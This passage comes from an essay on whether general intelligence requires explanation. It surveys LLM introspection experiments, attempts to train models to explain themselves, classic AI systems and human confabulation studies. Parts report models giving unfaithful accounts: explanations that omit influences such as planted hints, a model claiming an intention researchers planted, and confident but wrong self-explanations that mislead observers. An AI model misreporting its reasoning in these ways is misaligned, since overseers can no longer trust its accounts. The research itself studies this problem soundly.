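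Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. But when it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

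In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model came closer to explaining a decision. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally, the model said it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity and not only on the text, although here it claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

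Later studies reproduced the detection result in open models but questioned what it means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model detected many injections, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But the models often named the wrong concept, which suggests that they detected something unusual without access to what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even correct detection requires a model to represent its own states, since the model might only be reacting to an irregularity and reporting it.

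The 20% rate may also understate what models can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection appear in a model's middle layers and weaken before it writes its answer. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing the activity linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

Even a successful report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey notes that the experiment cannot confirm such descriptions. He regards only the detection and the name of the concept as verified.

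### Training models to explain themselves

Most models receive no specific training in describing their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to provide it. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, ran Qwen3-8B with and without it, and used the results to train a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They ran a similar experiment with changes to the model's internal activity. These are the shares of new cases in which the whole prediction was right:

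| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

A follow-up, *Introspective Coupling* (2026), also found that an untrained model gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time on three tasks.

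Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access, but their third experiment suggests that similarity between the explaining model and the explained model may be enough to produce such an advantage. They trained several models to describe what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activity represent. Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B itself (76.2), while the less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The training also produces a separate copy that explains the original model, so this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

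Hase and Potts instead trained models to write more revealing reasoning. Their method rewards a chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict what the first would answer without a hint planted in the question. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the successful rewrites become training examples. This raised the detection score for hints by about 35 points. On general questions without hints, it improved predictions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one.

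The type of training also affects how faithful a model's explanations are. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models trained on labelled examples became better at recognising when an inserted word had changed their answer, but when asked to explain the answer, they still often wrote that the word had no effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, made them mention such influences more often. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations produced with an outside attribution method. This generally made the models' own explanations more faithful, including in styles not used in training.

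Karvonen and colleagues obtained the broadest improvement by training models on odd behaviour collected from conversations. The trained models were better at predicting how changes to new prompts would affect their own behaviour. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included. Their predictions were close in accuracy to, but not clearly better than, those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer.

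Training models to write full explanations worked less well. In tests with planted hints, the largest model trained this way correctly attributed its answer to the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict what the model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

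## The argument that general learning requires explanation

Some researchers hold that a machine has to explain the world, at least to itself, to learn about it. A machine might do this well even if it explains its own behavior badly. Roger Schank, who studied how people and programs understand stories while at Yale University, was an early proponent of this view. He held that explanation is "at the heart of intelligence" because people have to understand the causes of what they observe before they can plan or predict intelligently.

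### Learning from surprises

An earlier program from Schank's group, IPP, learned without considering causes. It read newspaper reports of terrorist attacks and generalised from features that occurred together. After reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, it concluded that bombings in India always kill two people. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, attribute this error to the method, which could judge a feature's importance only by how often it appeared. Programmers can't solve this by listing the important features in advance, because different features matter in different events. The time of day hardly matters when a car breaks down, but it may matter a lot for an accident at 2 a.m., if that is when the bars close. A learner that knows what caused an event knows which features to remember, and can learn from a single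 case.

Explanations also help a learner correct the belief that misled it. Suppose a restaurant guide recommends a place and the meal is bad. An incompetent chef would explain the meal, but not why the diner expected a good one. Discovering that the guide always praises its advertisers would explain the diner's mistake and help the diner judge later recommendations. Schank and Gregg Collins had argued in 1982 that learning requires the ability to explain failed expectations, as Collins recalled in *Teleology + Bugs = Explanations* (1985).

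This claim is about learning, and Schank didn't define intelligence by any single ability. Schank and Owens (1987), in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, list five features of intelligence: communication, self-knowledge, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. They add that something could lack any one of these and still count as intelligent. But they thought the chess machines of the time, the best of which played at a world-class level, lacked something essential because the machines didn't remember their games or learn from their failures.

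### How SWALE explained a racehorse's death

Swale was the best three-year-old racehorse of 1984. He died suddenly in his stall a few days after a major victory, and nobody discovered why. Schank's group used the story to test a program, also called SWALE, that builds new explanations by adapting old ones.

The program stores explanations as patterns. One of them, "killed for the insurance money", applies to untimely deaths. The pattern includes the circumstances that make this explanation plausible, such as heavy insurance and relatives who did not love the victim, and the chain of beliefs that leads from the beneficiary's motives to the murder. Because the program stores the whole chain, it can replace one link and keep the rest.

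SWALE dealt with the horse's death in five steps:

1. It noticed that the death was surprising. In its stored outline of a racehorse's life, a horse races for a few years, lives on a stud farm for a few more and then dies. Swale had died while he was still racing.
2. It searched for explanations of similar deaths. It first considered a road accident, but rejected this because people supervise valuable racehorses closely. It then looked for something unusual about Swale and found his excellent physical condition. This led it to Jim Fixx, a very fit runner who died when exertion overtaxed a hereditary heart defect.
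3. It checked whether the explanation fitted. Fixx ran because he was a jogger, and horses don't jog.
4. It adapted the explanation by looking for something else that would have made Swale run, and found racing. The new explanation was that racing had overtaxed a heart defect.
5. It generalised the explanation and stored it. Jogging and racing are both forms of physical exertion, so the new pattern covers any exertion that overtaxes a defective heart. It could now explain the early death of a plough horse.

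Other memories led to other explanations, some of them fanciful:

| Stored case or saying | New explanation |
|---|---|
| Janis Joplin, a rock star who died of a drug overdose | Swale took drugs to escape the pressure of being a star |
| Janis Joplin | A trainer gave Swale performance-enhancing drugs, and he died of an accidental overdose |
| "Too much sex will kill you" | Swale had a heart attack from the excitement of thinking about life on the stud farm |

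Schank and Leake see this as a modest form of creativity. In their view, creative people retrieve knowledge that others wouldn't apply to a situation and change it until it fits, rather than making ideas out of nothing.

SWALE relied on its programmers for the patterns, the rules for adapting them and the facts about horses. The program could accept an explanation simply because nothing in its memory contradicted it, and it had no way to find out whether Swale really had a heart defect. SWALE shows how an explanation can help a machine learn from a single case, but it doesn't show that a machine needs explanations to learn the same thing.

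### The explanation hypothesis

Thórisson argues for that stronger conclusion. His explanation hypothesis concerns only the explanations that a learner produces for its own use, whether or not it can explain anything to others. The argument goes as follows:

1. A general learner encounters phenomena that its designers did not foresee. It starts out knowing almost nothing about them and has no teacher.
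2. Some of its first ideas will be wrong, perhaps most of them. It must therefore treat them as hypotheses and be able to revise them.
3. It has to form these hypotheses from what it already knows. Nobody can list in advance which old knowledge will be relevant to a new phenomenon, so the learner must work this out on the spot from its observations and goals. Thórisson calls this abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.
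4. The learner can observe only a tiny part of the world, so some of its hypotheses will conflict. It learns successfully only if these conflicts decrease over time.
5. To resolve a conflict, it has to weigh arguments for and against each hypothesis in the light of experience. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation, and choosing the best one is also abduction.
6. General learning without a teacher therefore requires explanation both to create hypotheses and to choose between them.

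He adds a possible third use, in which a learner with several ways of producing explanations applies the same reasoning to work out which is most reliable.

Thórisson judges knowledge by its usefulness, because a learner in a complicated world can rarely be certain of the truth. For example, someone who believes that carotene in their food makes flamingos pink can test this by changing a flamingo's diet. One body of knowledge is better than another if its general statements are right more often and contradict each other less.

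If the hypothesis is right, a general learner must know about causes and effects and be able to reason, inspect some of its own knowledge, and build its models from smaller parts. A system that records only statistical associations could not be a general learner, however much data it had.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a machine might learn in some way that doesn't involve reasoning. Thórisson replies that information about a new phenomenon arrives in pieces, at different times and places, so the learner must store its knowledge in separate parts that it can find, compare and revise. The system must also judge which parts the evidence supports, and he argues that any mechanism that does this is functionally equivalent to reasoning.

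Another objection is that the hypothesis assumes a "language of thought", a controversial philosophical theory that minds think using sentence-like representations. Thórisson accepts this only in the loosest sense, that thinking follows rules of some kind. He adds that any system that successfully controls something must contain a model of it, citing a 1970 proof by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby.

Artificial neural networks are a more obvious counterexample, because they learn without any built-in reasoning about hypotheses. In 2021, Thórisson replied that they did not learn cumulatively. He said that they learned in a single training session, after which learning was switched off, and that they could not isolate and revise individual pieces of their learned knowledge. He allowed that future networks might do so, but predicted that cumulative learning would require significant design changes.

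Animals raise a similar problem. A rabbit learns to avoid danger and find its way through a forest without explaining anything. Thórisson replies that the rabbit does rely on explanations, but through processes it can't inspect or report. A rabbit applies its skills to fewer kinds of situation than a person does, and he attributes such differences to differences in how animals reason.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

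Thórisson considers the objections "rather effortlessly deflected", perhaps because he defines explanation very broadly. If a critic describes another way to choose between hypotheses, Thórisson can say that it counts as explanation too.

The loan model shows how little his definition requires. Suppose a program has seen only applicants whose income (I) and clean record (A) coincide, and it stores three rules that fit them all. A new applicant with a high income and arrears then gets a score of 60:

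| Rule | Predicted score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 20·I + 10·A + 20·I·A | 60 | keep |
| 40 + 50·I | 90 | reject |
| 40 + 50·A | 40 | reject |

Thórisson's minimum for an explanation is two hypotheses about overlapping things and one piece of evidence that favours one of them. The program meets this minimum by comparing three numbers with 60. But it contains nothing about why a lender would care about arrears, and it would work the same way if the columns had meaningless names.

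In this broad sense, the hypothesis means little more than that a learner with conflicting hypotheses must have some way to choose between them. In a narrower sense, explaining means building explicit causal models and arguments about them. The claim is then more interesting, but the premises no longer prove it, because they show only that a learner must resolve conflicts, which it might do without argument. Evolution, for instance, also selects among alternatives, and *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) counts the result as knowledge, such as how to survive in a particular environment, but not as explanation.

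A substantive claim between these two senses is that a general learner must store its knowledge in parts that it can find and revise separately. This could be false, because a neural network whose knowledge is spread over billions of parameters might learn generally without storing it that way.

### AERA and NARS

Thórisson leaves empirical tests to future research and suggests several systems that researchers could use. These include NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which treats its conclusions as open to revision, and his own group's AERA (Auto-Catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which builds networks of causal models from its experience. AERA has learned complex tasks that involve interaction between people and robots. In 2021 Thórisson considered this the only known demonstration of the kind of general learning he had in mind.

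*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis that Thórisson supervised, examines whether AERA and NARS could explain what they have learned. It sets four requirements: causal knowledge, self-inspection, confidence estimates, and reasoning. Rörbeck argues that a system with a map of causes and effects can work backwards from a goal to the commands that would achieve it. One AERA example is a task in which a hand grabs a sphere.

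Even if both systems can explain what they learn, that doesn't show that they need explanations to learn. To test this, researchers could disable the parts of AERA that produce explanations and see whether it still learns unfamiliar tasks. They could also compare AERA with a system of a different design on the same tasks. If a neural network without causal models learned them just as well, the narrower version of the hypothesis would be wrong.

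### Deutsch's argument

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch treats the ability to create new explanations as the mark of general intelligence. His essay *Creative blocks* (2012) begins with the universality of computation, which means that a computer can in principle emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone wants. Since this includes what brains do, Deutsch concludes that AGI must be possible. Yet he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

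Deutsch thought that researchers had misunderstood what they were trying to build. Programmers usually specify what a program should output. Suppose they want a new explanation of dark matter, the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If they could list the acceptable explanations, they would already have created them, and the program's answer would not be new. Deutsch concluded that nobody can specify creativity the way they specify a program's other functions.

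He also denied that a program could derive explanations from repeated observations. The years on the calendars he saw had always begun with 19, but he wasn't surprised when they began with 20. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess at explanations and then criticise and test them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that an AGI should be free to make such guesses. The book's editor notes that several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

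Deutsch's idea applies much more narrowly than Thórisson's. In Thórisson's account, a rabbit explains things to itself, whereas Deutsch thinks human brains differ in kind from all other physical systems, including ape brains.

A published review of Deutsch's argument agrees with him about fallibilism, the view that all knowledge is provisional and open to correction. It argues that agents need creative explanations and that fallibilism makes it easier for them to create and maintain models. But it calls his claim that AI research had made no progress debatable, if not mistaken.

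His two examples are also weaker than they look. A program that had seen only years beginning with 19 might well expect the next year to begin with 19 too, but one that had also learned arithmetic and read about earlier centuries could work out what follows 1999. The dark matter example leaves out that people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. A proof checker, for instance, can confirm a proof nobody had thought of before.

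Thomas updates Deutsch's argument for language models. He defines AGI as a system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates such knowledge, and competence as how well it applies that knowledge. By these definitions, many current AI systems are highly competent but not very intelligent, even though they absorb a huge number of human explanations in training.

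One of his arguments is that observation alone can't reveal causes. Suppose that low income and arrears usually occur together. Low income may cause arrears, arrears may make it harder to get a good job, or illness may cause both. Paying off the arrears would have different effects in each case, but all three could produce identical records, so collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. This seriously limits passive learning, but it is much less of a limit for a model that can run programs or propose experiments.

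Thomas also argues that a language model can compute only a fixed set of functions, determined by its design, its vocabulary and the maximum length of its input. Training only selects among these functions, and extra time to reason doesn't add any. But the set is enormous, and every theory that fits in the available text is a possible output, just as every theory a physicist could write down is a possible sequence of letters. This limit therefore doesn't stop a model from writing an explanation that nobody has written before.

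### The test that Altman proposed

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would convince him that an AI had general intelligence. Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that Altman was at an event in Berlin and had named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, and that the host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the model would also have to explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

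He later put more emphasis on the choice of problem. He wrote that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and that we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story. This adds a requirement, because a system might create an excellent explanation without having decided for itself that the question was worth asking.

### An explanation that Claude found

In October 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude solved a long-standing mystery in cryptography. ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. A US standard from 2000 lists curves that its designers derived from 20-byte numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals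 ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had produced the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

Faridi reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning this story. Claude found a different answer in less than half an hour. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) outlines the method. Claude noticed a pattern in the leading bits of the numbers that pointed to a standard random number generator. It then worked out the generator's internal state with lattice reduction, a mathematical technique that can recover hidden numbers from partial information.

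The seeds turned out to come from a generator that someone had started with the current time. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure and confirms it with his own program. The generator produces one byte at a time, and each group of 20 bytes is a candidate seed. If a candidate doesn't give a valid curve, the program tries the next. The five main curves come from these starting times:

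| Curve | Generator started (UTC) | Candidate that gave the curve |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

Claude reasoned from unexplained numbers to a hypothesis about how someone had produced them in 1997 and 1998, which is abduction in the ordinary sense. Unlike SWALE's explanation of the racehorse's death, this hypothesis could be tested, and it passed. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 candidates for each second, the probability of matching a given 20-byte seed by chance is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

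The explanation also meets Deutsch's standard, which Thomas adopts, that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. If the starting time is wrong by one second, the generator produces different numbers that no longer match. The explanation based on a joke sentence that nobody could remember was much easier to vary.

The answer also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any starting time from those two years and then chosen among the first 16 suitable candidates. That would give about a billion (2³⁰) options, but the sabotage method researchers had described needed 2⁷⁰. The starting times he lists produced 21 valid seeds, but the published standards include only 10 of them, and nobody has found a convincing reason for the omissions.

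### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, they are:

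determinant = a·d − b·c

permanent = a·d + b·c

For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combine the products for every possible choice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut for computing it quickly. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least among methods that use only addition and multiplication. The new proofs, both with computer-checked versions, show that he was right.

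张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

A proof isn't always an explanation. A computer can confirm that every step is valid even if no reader understands why the theorem is true. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are therefore stronger evidence that AI can create new knowledge than that it can explain the world. The answer about the seeds is better evidence that AI can explain, because it identifies the cause of something that had puzzled people for decades.

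### What the discoveries mean for the two arguments

The discoveries contradict Deutsch's 2012 view that the field had made no progress. Nobody gave Claude a list of acceptable answers, and its explanation of the seeds was new. But the discoveries don't meet his later condition, because people chose both problems. An Anthropic employee asked about the seeds, and Valiant had posed his conjecture 47 years earlier. A follower of Deutsch can therefore still deny that these systems have general intelligence, but no longer on the grounds that they can't produce new explanations.

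The consequences for Thórisson's hypothesis depend on how one describes the models. On one reading, the models are evidence against it. Their developers trained them to predict text and then to produce outputs that earn rewards. Unlike AERA's designers, they did not build in a module for causal models or a procedure for comparing hypotheses. If a system designed without these components can find explanations that experts had missed, designers don't need to build them in.

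On the other reading, the models' written reasoning is that machinery. A model that reasons at length can write down a guess, work out what would follow from it, run a program to check it and try something else. Each guess is a separate piece of text that the model can return to and revise. Thórisson said that a learner needed this ability and that the networks of 2021 lacked it. Training produced this process, which the developers didn't design in detail.

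The second reading fits the work on the seeds better, since Claude identified a likely generator and then tested the idea by calculation. But written reasoning can leave out influences on a model's answer, so a plausible argument isn't proof that it produced the answer. Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning wouldn't settle the question, because the model might fail because it had lost explanations, or because it had less computation and nowhere to store intermediate results.

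Solving a new problem is also different from learning from it. Thórisson's hypothesis is about systems that keep learning from experience, and most language models still don't do this in the way he described. Thomas notes that they learn during training, but that errors they make in use typically don't change their parameters. In an interview that CMSWire had published by March 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed assistants that adapt to their users. He said that a model should ideally change over time instead of just having a user's data in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, but that the technique for this "has not been cracked yet".

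But learning after deployment may not require new parameters. Thórisson defines learning as turning experience into some representation in an agent's memory, and he doesn't specify the medium. A model that saves notes on what it tried and why it failed, and uses them to do better on later problems, would be learning in his sense. Its notes would also be the kind of separate, revisable knowledge that he says a general learner needs. A fair test would therefore be to give models a long series of unfamiliar problems and compare those that can save explanations with those that can save only their answers. If the second group improved just as much, that would cast serious doubt on Thórisson's hypothesis.

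## The argument that a human-level machine must be able to explain itself

Thórisson and Deutsch are concerned with explanations of the world. The other version of the claim is that a machine with general intelligence should be able to explain why it decided or acted as it did. Świechowski argued for this in 2022, as one of five reasons to think deep neural networks were not ready to lead to AGI.

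### Świechowski's argument

His argument is only a few sentences long. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. When people attempt a complex task that requires intelligence, they can explain their thinking and justify their decisions or actions.
2. On the rare occasions when they can't, they put the decision down to instinct, impulse or intuition.
3. Definitions of AGI measure a machine's performance on tasks and compare it with human intelligence.
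4. A machine with general intelligence should therefore be able to justify its decisions and actions in a similar way.
5. Neural networks are among the least explainable models, and they don't inherently work with concepts that could appear in an explanation.
6. Neural networks, as they stood in 2022, therefore fell short of general intelligence in this respect.

Świechowski leaves sentience, self-awareness and motivation out of the discussion, so the argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious.

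The weak point in the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. A machine can match human intelligence without copying everything people do when they think. Schank and Owens remark that only a psychologist would rush to build a machine that does sums by counting on its fingers. The argument also needs the premise that justifying decisions is part of intelligence and not just a human habit, but Świechowski doesn't defend that premise.

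He also thought explanation tools offered too little to fill the gap. They provide feature importance, estimates of uncertainty and error, examples, and visual summaries. Decision trees are readable without such tools, but he considered them much less effective than deep learning on the complex problems it is used for.

The outside tools have improved since then, and SPEX can now find combinations of words that together affect a model's output. But even a perfect outside tool would not satisfy Świechowski, because the tool would be doing the explaining, not the machine. Language models are a much bigger change. A current model will justify almost any answer in plain words and respond to follow-up questions, which looks very much like the "similar form of justification" he asked for. The main complaint about neural networks used to be that they gave no reasons, but now it is that their stated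 reasons can leave out what influenced the answer.

His fifth step also looks weaker now, because Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts suggest that networks may work with recognisable concepts even though nobody programmed them to.

Some researchers still consider the whole approach mistaken. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues object that research on explainable AI produces after-the-fact rationales and doesn't try to show how a system reached its output. They instead build robots that reason with explicit knowledge. In one demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle search a flat for a man's lost keys. On-screen panels show how each robot interpreted his request, what it plans to do next and why. For instance, the ground vehicle asks him where he last saw the keys because its search plan requires that information.

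Like MYCIN's traces, the panels show the knowledge the program reasons with. They don't cover the parts that rely on machine learning, such as controlling movement. Nirenburg and colleagues see no problem in this, since it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it keeps its balance. Świechowski makes a similar allowance for people in the second step.

### Michie, Forbus, and Schank and Owens

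Other researchers have wanted machines to explain themselves for different reasons. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park who became a pioneer of British AI, worried that people would lose control of them. The web page *importance of explainability* quotes *The Creative Computer*, his 1984 book with Rory Johnston. They warned that computer systems had to fit what they called the "human window", or they would become too complex and opaque for anyone to control. They wanted engineers to prioritize clarity to people over the most efficient use of the machine.

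Michie later turned this into a standard for learning programs. As Besold and Uckelman describe it, his 1988 scheme has three levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | The program's predictions improve with more data |
| Strong | It also states what it has learned in symbols |
| Ultra-strong | It also teaches users what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone |

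A program that learned the loan rule and printed 40 + 20·I + 10·A + 20·I·A would be strong. It would be ultra-strong only if loan officers who read its output judged applicants better than officers who studied the same past cases without it. The ultra-strong criterion measures an explanation by its effect on the reader, so a machine could meet it with one audience but not another.

*Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996), which Michie wrote with Stephen Muggleton, accompanies the standard with a design. It proposes that software that deals with people should have two layers, one that does the work and another that describes the program's knowledge and answers questions while it runs. This makes a program easier to question, but the answers are reliable only insofar as the two layers match. None of this implies that an opaque machine would be unintelligent. Michie and Johnston's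 warning makes most sense if such a machine could be very capable.

Kenneth Forbus (2016), in *Software Social Organisms*, argues that achieving human-level AI amounts to creating software that can take part in human culture, starting as an apprentice. Besold and Uckelman add that taking part in society requires effective and efficient communication, which requires an adequate ability to explain. Forbus and Hinrichs (2017), in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, argue that since we can't look inside the people and animals we work with, machines should be able to work with us on our terms.

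The mention of animals shows the limits of this argument. A shepherd can work with a dog for years without getting an explanation from it. Explanation matters more for an apprentice, whose teacher needs to know whether a mistake came from carelessness or misunderstanding. So Forbus gives a good reason to want explanations from a machine that works among people, but a machine could be highly intelligent without working among them.

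Schank and Owens include self-knowledge among their five features of intelligence. They mean only that an intelligent person knows what they know, and wouldn't start on a problem if they knew that finishing it required a fact they lacked and couldn't reasonably obtain. Such self-knowledge is useful for planning even if the person never explains a decision to anyone.

The paper is not entirely consistent about whether the features are necessary. Its abstract says every human, animal or intelligent machine must show them to some degree, but the text allows any one of them to be missing. The paper's examples fit the second position better. Schank and Owens point out that some people whom everyone considers intelligent are impossible to talk to, and that it would be unfortunate if everyone treated a traveller as a moron for not speaking the local language. Likewise, a person who can't explain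 a decision may lack only the words.

### Experiments in which people explain themselves badly

Świechowski's first step is a claim about people, and psychologists have tested it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. All four pairs were identical, so each should have attracted about a quarter of the choices:

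| Position | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Far left | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Far right | 40% |

No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various categories. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

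Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an outsider would. These explanations are correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. A shopper might compare the pairs from left to right and move on to the next whenever it seems at least as good. The shopper would then often end up at the far right while judging only quality. "I chose it for the quality" would be a fair account of what the shopper was trying to do, even though it leaves out why the shopper ended up with the last pair.

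Choice blindness is harder to explain away. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with hidden cards to give them the face they had rejected instead.

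Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. In the other cases they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. These explanations were hard to tell apart from those for genuine choices. This shows that a fluent and confident reason is poor evidence of a real memory of deciding, though it doesn't show that the explanations for genuine choices were false.

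People can also be sure that something did not influence them when it did. Forbus and Hinrichs describe a 2007 experiment by Samuel Day and Dedre Gentner in which reading one story affected how people interpreted a second. The readers were certain that the second story was self-contained and that the first had not influenced them.

A striking example is a patient known as P.S., whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to the right half. P.S. then picked a related picture with each hand. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half had not seen. P.S. said without hesitation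 that the claw belonged to the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false account without intending to deceive. P.S.'s spoken explanation relied on the same kind of evidence an observer would have had, namely the claw and the two chosen pictures. But he was one patient with an unusual brain, so his case shows that confabulation is possible but not how common it is in healthy people.

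Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found a related weakness, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip or a cylinder lock. The students then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a test question such as how to pick the lock. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures.

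A lock is an external object, so the study doesn't test how well people explain their own decisions. It is still relevant to Świechowski's first step, because people who feel they can explain something often find they can't when they try. The general impression that people can explain their decisions may be equally unreliable.

### When people's accounts are accurate

These experiments mostly set up situations in which the real cause was hidden, trivial or easy to overlook. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a verbal report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report well on what they are attending to at the time. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 while thinking aloud can list the intermediate results, which will usually match their errors and the time they take. People do much worse if the question comes later, or if it asks for a general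 reason or a cause they never noticed.

On this view, the shoppers failed because they were asked about an influence they had never noticed. They might have done well if they had described their comparisons as they made them. The distinction also fits Świechowski's argument, since he was writing about complex tasks that require intelligence, and choosing among four identical pairs of stockings is not such a task.

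Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more ordinary decisions in five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute.

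The researchers then inferred the weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights. Suppose a loan officer claims to give income a weight of 60, a clean record 40 and the postcode 0. If the weights inferred from the officer's decisions are 30, 20 and 0, the correlation is 1 because the proportions are the same. If they are 30, 20 and 25, the officer has been relying on the postcode, and the correlation drops to 0.33.

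Participants' reports were often very accurate:

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
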